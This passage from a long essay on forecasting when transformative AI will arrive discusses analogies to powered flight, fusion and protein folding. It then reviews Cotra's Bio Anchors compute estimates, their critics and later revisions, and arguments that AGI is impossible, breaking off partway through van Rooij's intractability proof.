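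The data have gaps. Nanjajjar couldn't find figures for many engines, some steam figures include the weight of the whole locomotive, and the bird figure comes from one species. None of this would change the conclusion much. A bigger worry is that everybody already knew when the first flight took place. It is much easier to guess the key variable in 2021, knowing what an aeroplane is, than it would have been to make a forecast in 1880.

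People at the time had noticed the same variable, though. When Wilbur Wright lectured to an engineering society in September 1901, published as *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), the society's president, Octave Chanute, introduced him by recalling that anyone who looked into flight soon decided the great obstacle was the lack of a light enough motor. Chanute gave figures for how much motors had improved in fifteen years. The table adds the Wrights' own engine, which produced 12 horsepower and weighed 180 pounds according to *1903 Engine*, a page on its history, and the engine of their rival Samuel Langley, for which Google Arts & Culture gives the ratio.

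| Engine | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|
| Locomotive, about 1886 | 200 |
| Ship's steam engine, about 1886 | 60 |
| Gas engine, 1901 | 12.5 to 15 |
| Light steam engine, 1901 | 10 |
| The Wrights' engine, 1903 | 15 |
| Langley's engine, 1903 | 2.4 |

The engine the Wrights flew with in 1903 was no better than the ones Chanute had described two years earlier. By 1901 engines were no longer what was holding back flight, as Wilbur Wright told an audience that year. Nearly eight years before, an 8,000-pound machine had lifted itself off the ground but failed because nobody could balance or steer it. Wright thought this problem had lasted so long because nobody had had enough practice. The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides in five years, but had spent only about five hours in the air.

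Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had the best engine in the world for its weight but never got a person into the air. He had flown small models and assumed that a bigger version would fly too. Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley's Feat—and Folly* describes how his aircraft dropped straight into the Potomac on 7 October 1903 and its wings snapped on the second attempt on 8 December. The Wrights flew nine days later, with an engine that weighed about six times as much per horsepower.

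This doesn't refute Kokotajlo, who says that more power alone won't make a bad design work. He claims that more power makes it easier to find a design that does work. He thinks that with engines a hundred times better, somebody would have flown a crude machine without the Wrights' insights.

Powered flight needed both a light engine and a way to control the aircraft, so its date depended on whichever came later. Gliders need no engine, so in principle somebody could have used them to solve the control problem decades earlier. Perhaps few good engineers tried because they saw no hope of a light engine. In that case the engine determined the decade, and control followed quickly because light engines had made it worth working on. This is plausible, but a single case can't rule out that the two arrived together by coincidence.

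### What a complicated brain is evidence of

Kokotajlo uses flight mainly to attack the common argument that powerful AI must be far off because the brain has some important property that evolution took ages to produce and nobody knows how to give to a machine. He thinks the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency are almost no evidence for long timelines.

Even if a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain were enough for transformative AI, human brains would still look the way they do. A brain ten times bigger would use far more energy and make birth even harder, so evolution would favour clever ways of saving space. Longer childhoods are dangerous, so evolution would also favour instincts that leave less to learn. Much of the brain's detail may only be there to make people want the things that help them reproduce.

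The likelihood ratio for the observation that brains are complicated is close to 1. If intelligence requires a complicated design, brains are certain to be complicated. If it doesn't, the probability that they are complicated anyway might be, say, 95%. Someone who began with a 50% credence that a complicated design is necessary should therefore raise it to about 51%.

This reply works against a list of the brain's features, but it is weaker against a list of abilities that researchers have tried for years to give AI without success, because those failures are more likely if the abilities are hard to produce.

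According to Kokotajlo, a good objection has to show two things about the missing property:

1. Powerful AI probably can't do without it.
2. Researchers probably won't find it soon after they have networks that are big enough and have trained for long enough.

Each of Longs's objections about birds fails one condition or the other. Aeroplanes did not need a bird's energy efficiency. AI Impacts compared the efficiency of flying machines and flying animals, and *flights of wonder*, which describes the project, reports that the animals were mostly more efficient. A monarch butterfly can probably fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in about a quarter of a raspberry. Airlines have done well without matching this. Aeroplanes did need control, but the Wrights worked it out within a few years.

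Kokotajlo also tries to write an objection that meets both conditions, based on the fact that people learn from far fewer examples than AI does. An AI that runs a company or leads an army can't practise millions of times, because its mistakes would do too much damage and the world would change before it had learned. Researchers had been trying to make learning more efficient for decades, and he imagines a sceptic showing that bigger networks improve too slowly to close the gap. He calls this a good argument but wasn't persuaded. He had made up its factual claims to show what a strong case would look like, and he suspected that someone in 1895 could have made an equally good argument about flight control.

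By the end of 2021, the AI system EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from about two hours' practice each, and it outscored human testers on the typical game. This weakens the second half of the sceptic's case but not the first, because a company can't be restarted after every mistake.

### Why there is no copy of the Sun

Fusion suggests that people can have an example in nature and still be far from building a useful machine. In 1939, about when physicists worked out the Sun's main reactions, Arthur Kantrowitz ran one of the earliest experiments in confining fusion fuel with magnets, according to *Nuclear Fusion, "AI," and Big Science* (2025). The United States released huge amounts of fusion energy when it tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but controlling that energy in a useful machine has proved much harder.

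In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired lasers at a pellet of fuel, delivering about 2 megajoules and getting about 3 from fusion. This was scientific breakeven, meaning the fuel released more energy than the lasers delivered to it. But *Nuclear Fusion, "AI," and Big Science* points out that the lasers used around 100 times the energy they delivered, so the shot returned only about 1.5% of the energy used. A 2025 shot released over four times what the lasers delivered, which on the same basis is still only about 4%. A power plant has to reach commercial breakeven, which counts all the energy needed to fire the reactor, and it also loses some of the heat when it makes electricity.

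Other groups are using magnets to hold the hot gas in place, and private companies have joined in. One of them, Helion, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028. At the end of 2026 there is still no fusion power plant.

The Sun is a poor model for a fusion power plant. It produces about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, while a resting person gives off more than 1 watt per kilogram. The Sun is bright because it is enormous, and its own gravity holds the fuel together. Producing a gigawatt of heat at the Sun's average rate would take about 5 billion tonnes of solar material. Engineers therefore need a much faster reaction in a much smaller space, and machines that confine the fuel with magnets have to heat it to about ten times the temperature of the Sun's centre.

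Some readers of Kokotajlo's essay suggested fusion as a counterexample. In 1950 an optimist could have named temperature and pressure as the key variables and called control of the gas a detail. One reader who followed the field thought the optimist would have been right about the variables but wrong about the levels needed, because matching the Sun isn't enough. This seems the best way to fit fusion into the comparison. A forecaster can know which quantity matters without knowing how much of it is enough. Bird muscle happened to be a good guide to how strong an aircraft engine had to be, but the Sun is a bad guide to what a reactor has to do.

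Kokotajlo still thought AI was more like flight, though he said he wasn't sure. He reasoned that extra computing power makes the rest of the problem easier. Researchers can use it to test more designs, or to make a network so large that its other weaknesses matter less.

### Proteins, and the hard problem that cells don't solve

In the early 1950s the biologists John Kendrew and Max Perutz were trying to make the first three-dimensional model of a protein, starting with a slab of sperm whale meat (McDonough 2024, *Did AI Solve the Protein-Folding Problem?*). Christian Anfinsen then found that many proteins fold without help in a test tube, so the order of the amino acids that make up a protein must contain all the information needed to determine its shape.

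In 1968 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out how strange it is that proteins fold so quickly. If each link in a protein chain of 100 can take three positions, the chain has about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes. Trying them all at ten trillion a second would take about 10^27 years, but most proteins fold within milliseconds or seconds.

Computer scientists later showed that the problem is probably too hard to solve quickly in every case. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for every case of it would also give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most experts believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

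In a simple model of folding, the protein is a string of beads on a grid. Some beads repel water, and the task is to find the arrangement in which as many of these as possible touch. *Remote Homology Detection in Proteins Using Graphical Models* (2013) reports that Berger and Leighton proved in 1998 that even this simplified problem is NP-hard. The writer Ramez Naam used protein folding as an example of exponential difficulty when arguing against rapid AI progress, and Gwern answers his argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

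Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He says he was arguing in 2008 that a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, at least for proteins chosen to be easy, and that people asked how he could know the problem was solvable. He later explained that ordinary physics folds proteins in every cell, and nobody has seen ordinary physics solve NP-hard problems quickly, so cells can't be solving one quickly when they fold a protein. Evolution also finds useful new proteins by changing one amino acid at a time, which it could hardly do if every small change scrambled the shape unpredictably.

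In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 scored 92.4 out of 100 in the main competition for predicting protein shapes. By the summer of 2022 biologists could download more than 200 million of its predictions. Yudkowsky had been right that the problem was solvable but had overestimated what solving it would take. AlphaFold was nowhere near a superintelligence, and it handled natural proteins, which he had expected to be harder than proteins chosen by a designer. However, his argument gave no date, and he could have made it just as well in 1970.

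Critics object that evolution had already picked out the easy cases of protein folding. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* explained in 1994 that only a small fraction of possible chains fold reliably. Random chains generally don't settle into a single shape, according to *Computational complexity of the landscape I*. Proteins that fold unpredictably put an organism at a disadvantage, so they tend to disappear.

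In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), Scott Aaronson argued that if somebody built an artificial protein to represent a hard mathematical puzzle, there would be no reason to expect it to fold quickly. He had tested a similar claim, that soap films find the shortest network connecting a set of pegs. They usually did with three or four pegs, but with more they often formed a network that wasn't the shortest, and sometimes left a peg out. The mathematical model of protein folding may also be unrealistic. In *Is protein folding problem really a NP-complete one?* (2013), Bahi, Bienia and colleagues found that the proof of the problem's hardness allows shapes that no real chain could take.

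The objection is correct, and it explains why Yudkowsky's prediction came true. He was wrong only if he meant that computers could predict the shape of every possible protein chain, which biologists rarely need. Similarly, a machine that has to match human thinking needs to handle only the cases that people can handle.

AlphaFold's success is limited evidence about other problems, because evolution and thousands of biologists had already produced much of the information it needed. It was trained on large public databases of protein sequences and of structures worked out in the laboratory over decades. It also compares related proteins from different species, since amino acids that change together often touch in the folded protein. Bustamante and colleagues complain that AlphaFold is a black box that explains little about how proteins fold or why some mutations make them misfold.

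### Why two came easily and one didn't

Engineers did best where they could do less than nature does. An aircraft can burn a lot of fuel and use a runway. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without modelling how it folds. A fusion plant, by contrast, has to produce far more power in a given volume than the Sun does, and at a competitive price.

Testing was also easier for flight and protein folding than for fusion. The Wrights could test a glider on a sand dune, and a programmer can check a prediction against a known structure in moments, but testing fusion at the National Ignition Facility requires a building ten storeys tall. Other industries helped too. Builders of ships, trains and cars paid for lighter engines, and video game buyers paid for much of the development of the graphics chips used in the deep-learning breakthrough of the early 2010s, which made AlphaFold possible.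 Fusion had less of this help, because hardly anyone outside the field needed a better way to hold gas at 100 million degrees.

AI resembles flight and protein folding on most of these points. Its experiments run on computers, other customers paid for the early chips, and it can learn from a huge written record of human answers. The main difference is how much the machine has to do. An aeroplane does one of the many things a bird can do, and nobody has built a machine that also lands on twigs, finds its own food and reproduces. AGI is defined as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task at no greater cost than a human, which is closer to matching everything a bird does. Transformative AI needs only a few very important abilities, so flight is a better comparison for it than for AGI.

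Three cases can't support much of a forecast, and they aren't a random sample. By Laplace's rule, two successes out of three would give the next attempt a 60% chance, but adding one more unfinished project, such as building machines that copy themselves as cells do, would cut this to 50%. Kokotajlo calls the case of flight weak evidence and wants someone to study many more attempts to copy nature.

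People can also choose an analogy to suit what they already believe. The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses flight to explain why he doubts predictions of human-level AI within two, three or even seven decades. He compares AI research after 1956 to hot-air balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the engine that made the first powered flight possible. In his analogy, AI has yet to match the later progress of aviation. He admits that he started with his beliefs and then found an analogy to fit.

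Powered flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, which is good evidence that it isn't very hard to evolve. Human-level intelligence has appeared only once, and because of the selection effect described earlier, even this single case is weak evidence of how hard it was to evolve. A forecaster who relies on the comparison with birds should therefore give it less weight than the history of engines alone would suggest. But how often something happens in nature is a poor guide to how easily people can copy it, since fusion happens in every star and is still hard for people to harness.

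## Estimating the resources without the method

People who think AI resembles flight usually say computation is the quantity that matters. If they are right, a forecaster could estimate how much computation a human-level machine needs, and when somebody will be able to afford it, without knowing how the machine will work.

Ajeya Cotra tried this in 2020 as a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). People call her report "Bio Anchors" because she based her estimates of the computation on biology. When she posted it as *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux", but it became the best-known AI forecast of its time.

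Her procedure has three steps:

1. Estimate how many FLOP somebody would need to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Project how fast better algorithms will cut that number, how fast computation will get cheaper, and how much more companies will spend on a single training run.
3. Find the year in which the largest run anybody would pay for is large enough.

Cotra thought AI might well transform the world through many interacting systems, as the Industrial Revolution came from many technologies. But it is much easier to estimate the resources needed for a single enormous training run.

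### Six guesses at how much is enough

The brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. If each carries a signal about once a second and each signal is equivalent to about one FLOP, the brain runs at about 10^15 FLOPS. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, put the plausible range at 10^13 to 10^17. Cotra assumed that AI would be ten times less efficient than the brain and so would need 10^16 FLOPS.

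That is only the computation needed to run the machine, and training it takes far more. *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander's summary of the report on Astral Codex Ten, explains how she estimated the training computation from the running computation. If each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) accounts for about 10 FLOP per second, the network has 10^15 parameters, about ten thousand times as many as GPT-3. Past trends suggest that training it would take at least 10^30 FLOP.

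The total also depends on the horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model improved it. You know the result of a slot machine pull within a second, but it might take ten years to learn whether the founder of a new company chose well. Cotra didn't know which horizon human-level work requires, so she used three ranges. The short one goes up to about 17 minutes, the medium one up to about 12 days, and the long one up to about 32 years.

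Cotra added three anchors that estimate the total in other ways. The table gives the middle of each estimate, as reported in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), and the weight she gave it.

| Anchor | What it takes to be enough | FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
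| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network on tasks of hours to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network on tasks of weeks to decades | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation animals' nervous systems have ever done | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | — | 10% |

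(Epoch AI swaps the weights of the short and long horizons. The ones here are Alexander's.)

The lifetime anchor shows how much judgement went into these numbers. A brain running at 10^15 FLOPS for the billion seconds of childhood and youth performs only 10^24 FLOP, barely more than it took to train GPT-3. If that were enough, somebody should already have built human-level AI by accident. Cotra set her figure ten thousand times higher, partly because human designs usually do worse than nature's.

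Cotra estimated evolution's computation by multiplying the 10^16 seconds since nervous systems evolved by 10^20 animals alive at a time and 10^5 FLOPS per animal, which assumes that every animal's nervous system computes only as much as a nematode worm's. The result, 10^41 FLOP, is close to what Shulman and Bostrom's neuron count implies at 1 FLOPS per neuron. The genome anchor is odder, since genome size doesn't track intelligence, and the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times the size of ours.

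In a 2021 interview, Cotra said that her estimate of the computation required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. Any date derived from it would have to depend mostly on how fast the available computation was approaching the amount required.

### When somebody can pay

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the FLOP required every two to three years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and spending to double every two years after that, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.

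Suppose the requirement is 10^33 FLOP, which would have cost $10^16 in 2020, or ten quadrillion dollars. If the price and the requirement each halve every 2.5 years, the cost after *t* years is

10^16 / 2^(0.8*t*) dollars

and the money available from 2025 on is

10^9 × 2^((*t* − 5)/2) dollars

These are equal when *t* is about 20. Somebody would therefore pay for the run around 2040, at a cost of roughly $170 billion.

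Cotra did this for every anchor, with a wide spread around each, and combined the results by weight. She got a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The median is later than 2040 because 65% of her weight is on requirements above 10^33, and because she expected the gains from hardware and algorithms to run out eventually. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that these results roughly matched her view at the time, but by 2022 she had moved her median earlier, to 2040.

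### An unknown key and an unknown lock

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). A human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People can see that this would be silly because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. Brains and future AI probably use computation just as differently, but nobody knows how either does. He argued that combining ignorance about the brain with ignorance about AI can't tell us when AGI will arrive.

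Alexander illustrates the worry with an imaginary Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist takes its size as an anchor. Ships are about 200 metres long in 1858 and double in length every 18 years, so the scientist calculates, using a rough figure for the Moon's size, that they will be as big as the Moon in 2052.

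Yudkowsky's historical example was Hans Moravec, the roboticist who had compared evolution with engineering in 1976. In 1988 Moravec projected when computers would match the brain's processing power and, according to Yudkowsky, predicted human-level AI for 2010. Computers reached his threshold in about 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow. Cotra could reply that Moravec had left out the computation needed for training, but Yudkowsky thought this only showed how little Moravec knew about what he was estimating.

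Several commenters on the essay said this misread Moravec. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped Cotra with her report, quoted the passage, which is a forecast about hardware. It says that a $10 million supercomputer would have humanlike power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. Kokotajlo found Moravec predicting elsewhere in the book that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038, which doesn't look foolish now. Moravec's hope in 1976 of closing the gap within ten years is a better example of the mistake Yudkowsky had in mind.

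Yudkowsky had a stronger argument about algorithms. New ones often do things that old ones couldn't do at any affordable scale. If progress in algorithms just halved the computation required every two or three years, the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players in 2016, with 8 to 16 times as much computation, and hardly anybody believes they could have.

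The evidence from chess is mixed on whether better algorithms can substitute for more computation. Christiano compared the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern one. Modern algorithms would have won that championship with about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have supplied well over 1,000 times more. But the old algorithms basically can't reach the 2015 standard of play, however much hardware they get. Better algorithms can replace computation over a small range, but Cotra needed the substitution to hold across about twelve orders of magnitude.

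### Bounding the date

Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy at the time, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), published two weeks before Yudkowsky's essay, he wrote that nobody would build transformative AI by the brute-force trial and error whose computing needs Cotra estimated. Her calculation also leaves out training data, good experiments and unexpected breakthroughs, any of which could move the date by decades.

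He thought Cotra's projections could still show which dates would be surprising. On those projections, by 2060 companies could afford nearly any training run that seemed worth imagining, and researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He put the chance of transformative AI by then at 50%, and could sympathise with estimates from 25% to 75%, but not with any outside that range. For 2036, his range was 10% to 50%.

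Kokotajlo replied that Karnofsky had reversed the burden of proof for 2036. AI could pass the point of no return by any of several routes, he argued, so the sceptic had to explain why all of them would fail. Karnofsky answered that someone could have said the same in 1970 or 1990. Kokotajlo thought the difference was that networks were now approaching the size of a brain.

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) describes the report as a tool for informing timelines, not for generating them alone. He would have taken an analysis based on watts seriously too, if AI had kept improving as it used more power and had begun to recognise speech and images just as its power use approached the brain's. Computation, unlike power, had roughly that record. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's comparison with watts, but it supports only the claim that computation matters, not that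 human-level AI requires as much of it as the brain uses.

Bounding the resources also works only if computation can make up for missing ideas. Even the evolution anchor is a safe upper limit only if evolution wasn't extraordinarily lucky and a simple simulated world would be enough.

### What the trends did

Alexander returned to the report in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. By then forecasters mostly expected AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He thought Cotra had been right about nearly everything her critics had attacked, but that her forecast was about twenty years too late.

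The key quantity is effective compute, which Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy defines as physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow about 3.6 times a year, and that it actually grew about 10.7 times. Physical computation alone grew 3.6 times a year in the largest training runs. Better algorithms also made each FLOP 3 times as useful each year, a 200% improvement, while Cotra had expected about 30%.

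Alexander quotes Cotra's warning that she had spent the least time on this input, the rate of algorithmic progress. She based it mainly on the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used, in which algorithms improved by about 70% a year. She lowered the figure because she expected slower progress on a transformative model, which researchers couldn't aim at directly. Later research suggested that algorithms instead improve fastest on hard tasks, where researchers still have easy gains to find. About a third of her error came from lowering the number and the rest from relying on the study.

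Marius Hobbhahn had questioned this input in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). He assumed that requirements would halve every 1.3 to 1.6 years, which is equivalent to algorithms improving by 54–70% a year. He was right about the direction, but his rate was still far below 200%. He also objected that Cotra had used single numbers instead of ranges for the most important growth rates.

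In 2022 Alexander changed several inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet at once, which hid their separate effects. He made algorithms improve faster, but he also made hardware improve more slowly, cut the spending limit to a tenth, and changed the weights. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. His faster algorithms had pulled the date forward, while most of the other changes had pushed it back.

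### The date under other inputs

If training AGI takes *G* times as much effective compute as the largest run today, and effective compute grows *g* times a year, the wait in years is

log *G* / log *g*

The largest training run in 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP, and the middle of Cotra's anchors is near 10^35, so the ratio between them, *G*, is about 10^12. The table changes one rate at a time. Cotra's expected growth in physical computation, a factor of about 2.8 a year, is inferred from Alexander's figures.

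| Inputs | Growth in effective compute | Years to close a gap of 10^12 |
|---|---|---|
| As expected in 2020 | 3.6 times a year | 21.6 |
| Only physical computation corrected | 4.7 times a year | 17.9 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3 times a year | 13.1 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 times a year | 11.7 |

An error in the anchor matters much less. If AGI needs a thousand times more computation than expected, the wait grows by 5.4 years at the slower rate and 2.9 years at the faster one. This is how Cotra could be uncertain about the requirement by 22 orders of magnitude and still get dates within the same few decades.

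The same formula gives a date for each anchor:

| Anchor | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

These dates assume that growth never slows, so the later ones are too early. Even the slower column has faster growth than Cotra's own forecast, since her assumptions for the years after 2025 together imply only about 2.5 times a year. John Crox, who wrote the report card on Davidson's model that Alexander relied on, expected physical computation to keep up its pace only until about 2030. After that, each new generation of data centres would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If growth fell from 10.7 to 3.6 times a year in 2030, the long-horizon date would move from 2034 to about 2037 and the evolution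 date from 2037 to about 2044.

The claim that the model gives about 2030 once its inputs are corrected also comes from Crox's *Takeoff Speeds Update* (2025). Alexander attributes that date to Epoch AI's growth figures, but Crox changed two inputs. He replaced growth of 2.5 times a year with about 12 times, which alone moved the date at which AI could automate the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. He also lowered the computation required from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32.

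For the second change, Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and estimated that companies had trained them with about 10^27 effective FLOP. Crox then extrapolated from those systems using Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP. This change alone moved the date to 2032. With both changes the model gave late 2028, and Crox's average across several scenarios was 2030.

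So roughly half of the shift came from measured growth and the rest from a judgement about what AI could already do. Crox calls that judgement hard to ground in evidence. In his most aggressive scenario, which started from 10% of tasks, AI automated everything by the end of 2026, and that hasn't happened. But in the same scenario AI did most of the research for papers in mathematics and computer science, which it has now done.

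### What no one has tested yet

Alexander argues that Cotra's method nearly worked, since correcting one or two of its growth rates produces today's consensus. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the consensus is itself a forecast and some of the people who hold it started from Cotra's framework. The agreement might show only that they share an assumption with her.

The record does support several of her choices. Companies built the enormous data centres she projected, and AI improved as they did. Better algorithms have mostly acted like a multiplier on computation, as she assumed. Yudkowsky thought a wholly new approach might replace deep learning, and none has yet, but he was right that AI was likely to come sooner than she said.

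*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) gives a harsher verdict. Guessing works well when every guess is roughly right. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of 2, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.6. Guessing fails when one of the inputs has no connection to reality, and the essay treats counting nematodes as a sign of that. It also argues that the computation AGI requires was the hard part of the problem, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody can know yet whether Cotra did, because there has been no AGI whose training computation could be checked.

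The author's point about recent progress is stronger. By one estimate, training GPT-5 took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, little more than twice as much as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. AI kept improving partly because companies let models compute for longer while answering, which Cotra's calculation leaves out. One commenter replied that this was a one-off gain, because long answers soon cost more than hiring a person. Alexander thinks the effect is too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude.

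On the figures above, the largest training runs passed the lifetime anchor in about 2025, and Crox's estimate for the systems of 2024 also comes to about 10^28 FLOP in 2020 terms. There is still no AGI by the strict definition. This is some evidence against the lifetime anchor, which had only 5% of Cotra's weight, and almost no evidence about the others. If growth continues, the largest training runs will reach the short-horizon anchor, which had 20%, around 2029, so the next three or four years will be more informative than the last six.

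Forecasters who use the method now have mostly dropped the biology. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, estimates the required effective compute from METR's measurements of time horizons, the length of tasks AI can do, measured by how long they would take a human expert. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this estimate for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its software engineers than give it up. Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the later update shortened the project's timelines slightly again.

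Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) that her 14 January forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. Measured time horizons are a better starting point than worms because they describe the AI systems themselves. But they don't show how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can take over research. The AI Futures team guessed between a few weeks and a few months, and the dates they forecast depend on that guess.

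## Arguments that it cannot be done

Forecasts based on computation assume that enough of it would eventually produce AGI. To allow for the unknown, Cotra put 10% on none of her anchors being enough, and Davidson put 10% on AGI being impossible. Others have argued directly that nobody can build it. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that machine learning can't produce AGI in any realistic amount of time.

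### Five meanings of "can't"

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts such arguments by the kind of limit they claim. They concern whether autoregressive language models, which produce text piece by piece, each piece depending on the ones before, can produce language as well as a person does. One possible test is whether anybody, including experts who check the facts and the reasoning, could tell the model from a person in any conversation.

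| Class | What the sceptic claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not computable | No program could do the task, even with unlimited time and memory | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem |
| Intractable | A program could do it, but would take far too long in complicated situations | Jerry Fodor on the "frame problem" of working out which beliefs a new event should change |
| Not learnable | An efficient program exists, but training can't find it from a feasible amount of data | The claimed proof by van Rooij and colleagues |
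| Not representable | No setting of the network's parameters would make it do the task | Emily Bender and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots" |
| Category error | Human language isn't a computation at all | Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued that a model trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning |

A problem is tractable if some program can solve it quickly, in the sense used earlier for protein folding. For a problem of size 100, a program that needs size² steps takes 10,000 steps, while one that needs 2^size steps takes about 10^30. The frame problem is intractable in general. But nobody claims that people always solve it exactly, so Guerzhoy reads Fodor as saying only that human-level language may be intractable. People get by with imperfect solutions, and perhaps a machine could too.

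The phrase "stochastic parrots" compares language models with n-gram models, which choose the next word by counting what followed the last few words in their training text. An n-gram model can't correctly add every pair of whole numbers, because it looks back only a fixed distance and the numbers can be longer than that. How far this argument applies to large neural networks depends on how much they resemble n-gram models, and Guerzhoy thinks the resemblance fades as they train for longer on more data.

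He finds that a surprising number of the arguments are really about learning. LeCun, for example, holds that human-level AI needs an internal model of how the world works and that language models don't have one. But mathematicians have proved that large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of functions, so a network containing such a model could exist. The dispute is about whether training on text would ever produce it. (This finding depends partly on Guerzhoy's own rules, since he treats a claim that networks lack some mechanism as a claim about learning by default.)

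The difference between a limit on learning and a proof that no program could do the task matters to a forecaster. Limits on learning depend on the data and the training method, which laboratories keep changing, while such a proof would hold forever. Guerzhoy thinks even the most precise arguments that human-level AI is impossible are far from proof, usually because cognitive scientists can't yet say exactly what people do, or because theorems about difficulty concern the hardest cases and give little information about typical ones.

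### A proof about Dr. Ingenia

Van Rooij and her colleagues accept that thinking may be a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person can exist. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to find such a program by machine learning. Ingenia has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

The data are pairs, each made of a situation and something a person might do in it. A string of at most *n* binary digits describes each situation, so *n* measures how complicated situations can get. *D* is the probability distribution that the pairs come from, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation *s*. Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

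Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the chance that a random guess would be humanlike, so the program only has to beat guessing by ε(*n*). Ingenia only has to find such a program with probability δ(*n*). Both ε(*n*) and δ(*n*) can be tiny, as long as they are at least 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d* once *n* is large. Suppose *n* is 100, *d* is 2, and each situation has two possible responses, one of them humanlike. Then a program that gets 50.01% of situations right is good enough, and Ingenia only has to find one once in 10,000 attempts.

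Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and use a reduction to show that it is intractable. A reduction is a proof that a quick solution to one problem would give a quick solution to another. If the second problem is known to have no quick solution, the first has none either.

Their other problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, is to say which of two cases holds for a supply of strings, each labelled 0 or 1, given a promise that one of them does. In the Perfect case, a short and efficient program predicts every label. In the Chance case, no short program does noticeably better than guessing. (When *n* is 100, its advantage might be at most 1 in 10^19.) Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so different. No quick method for it exists if, as most experts believe, even programs that can toss coins can't solve every problem in NP quickly.

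The reduction goes like this:

1. Suppose Ingenia had a quick method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the labelled strings, as if each string were a situation and each label were a behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh strings, and count how often it predicts the label.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats guessing, answer "Perfect". If not, answer "Chance".

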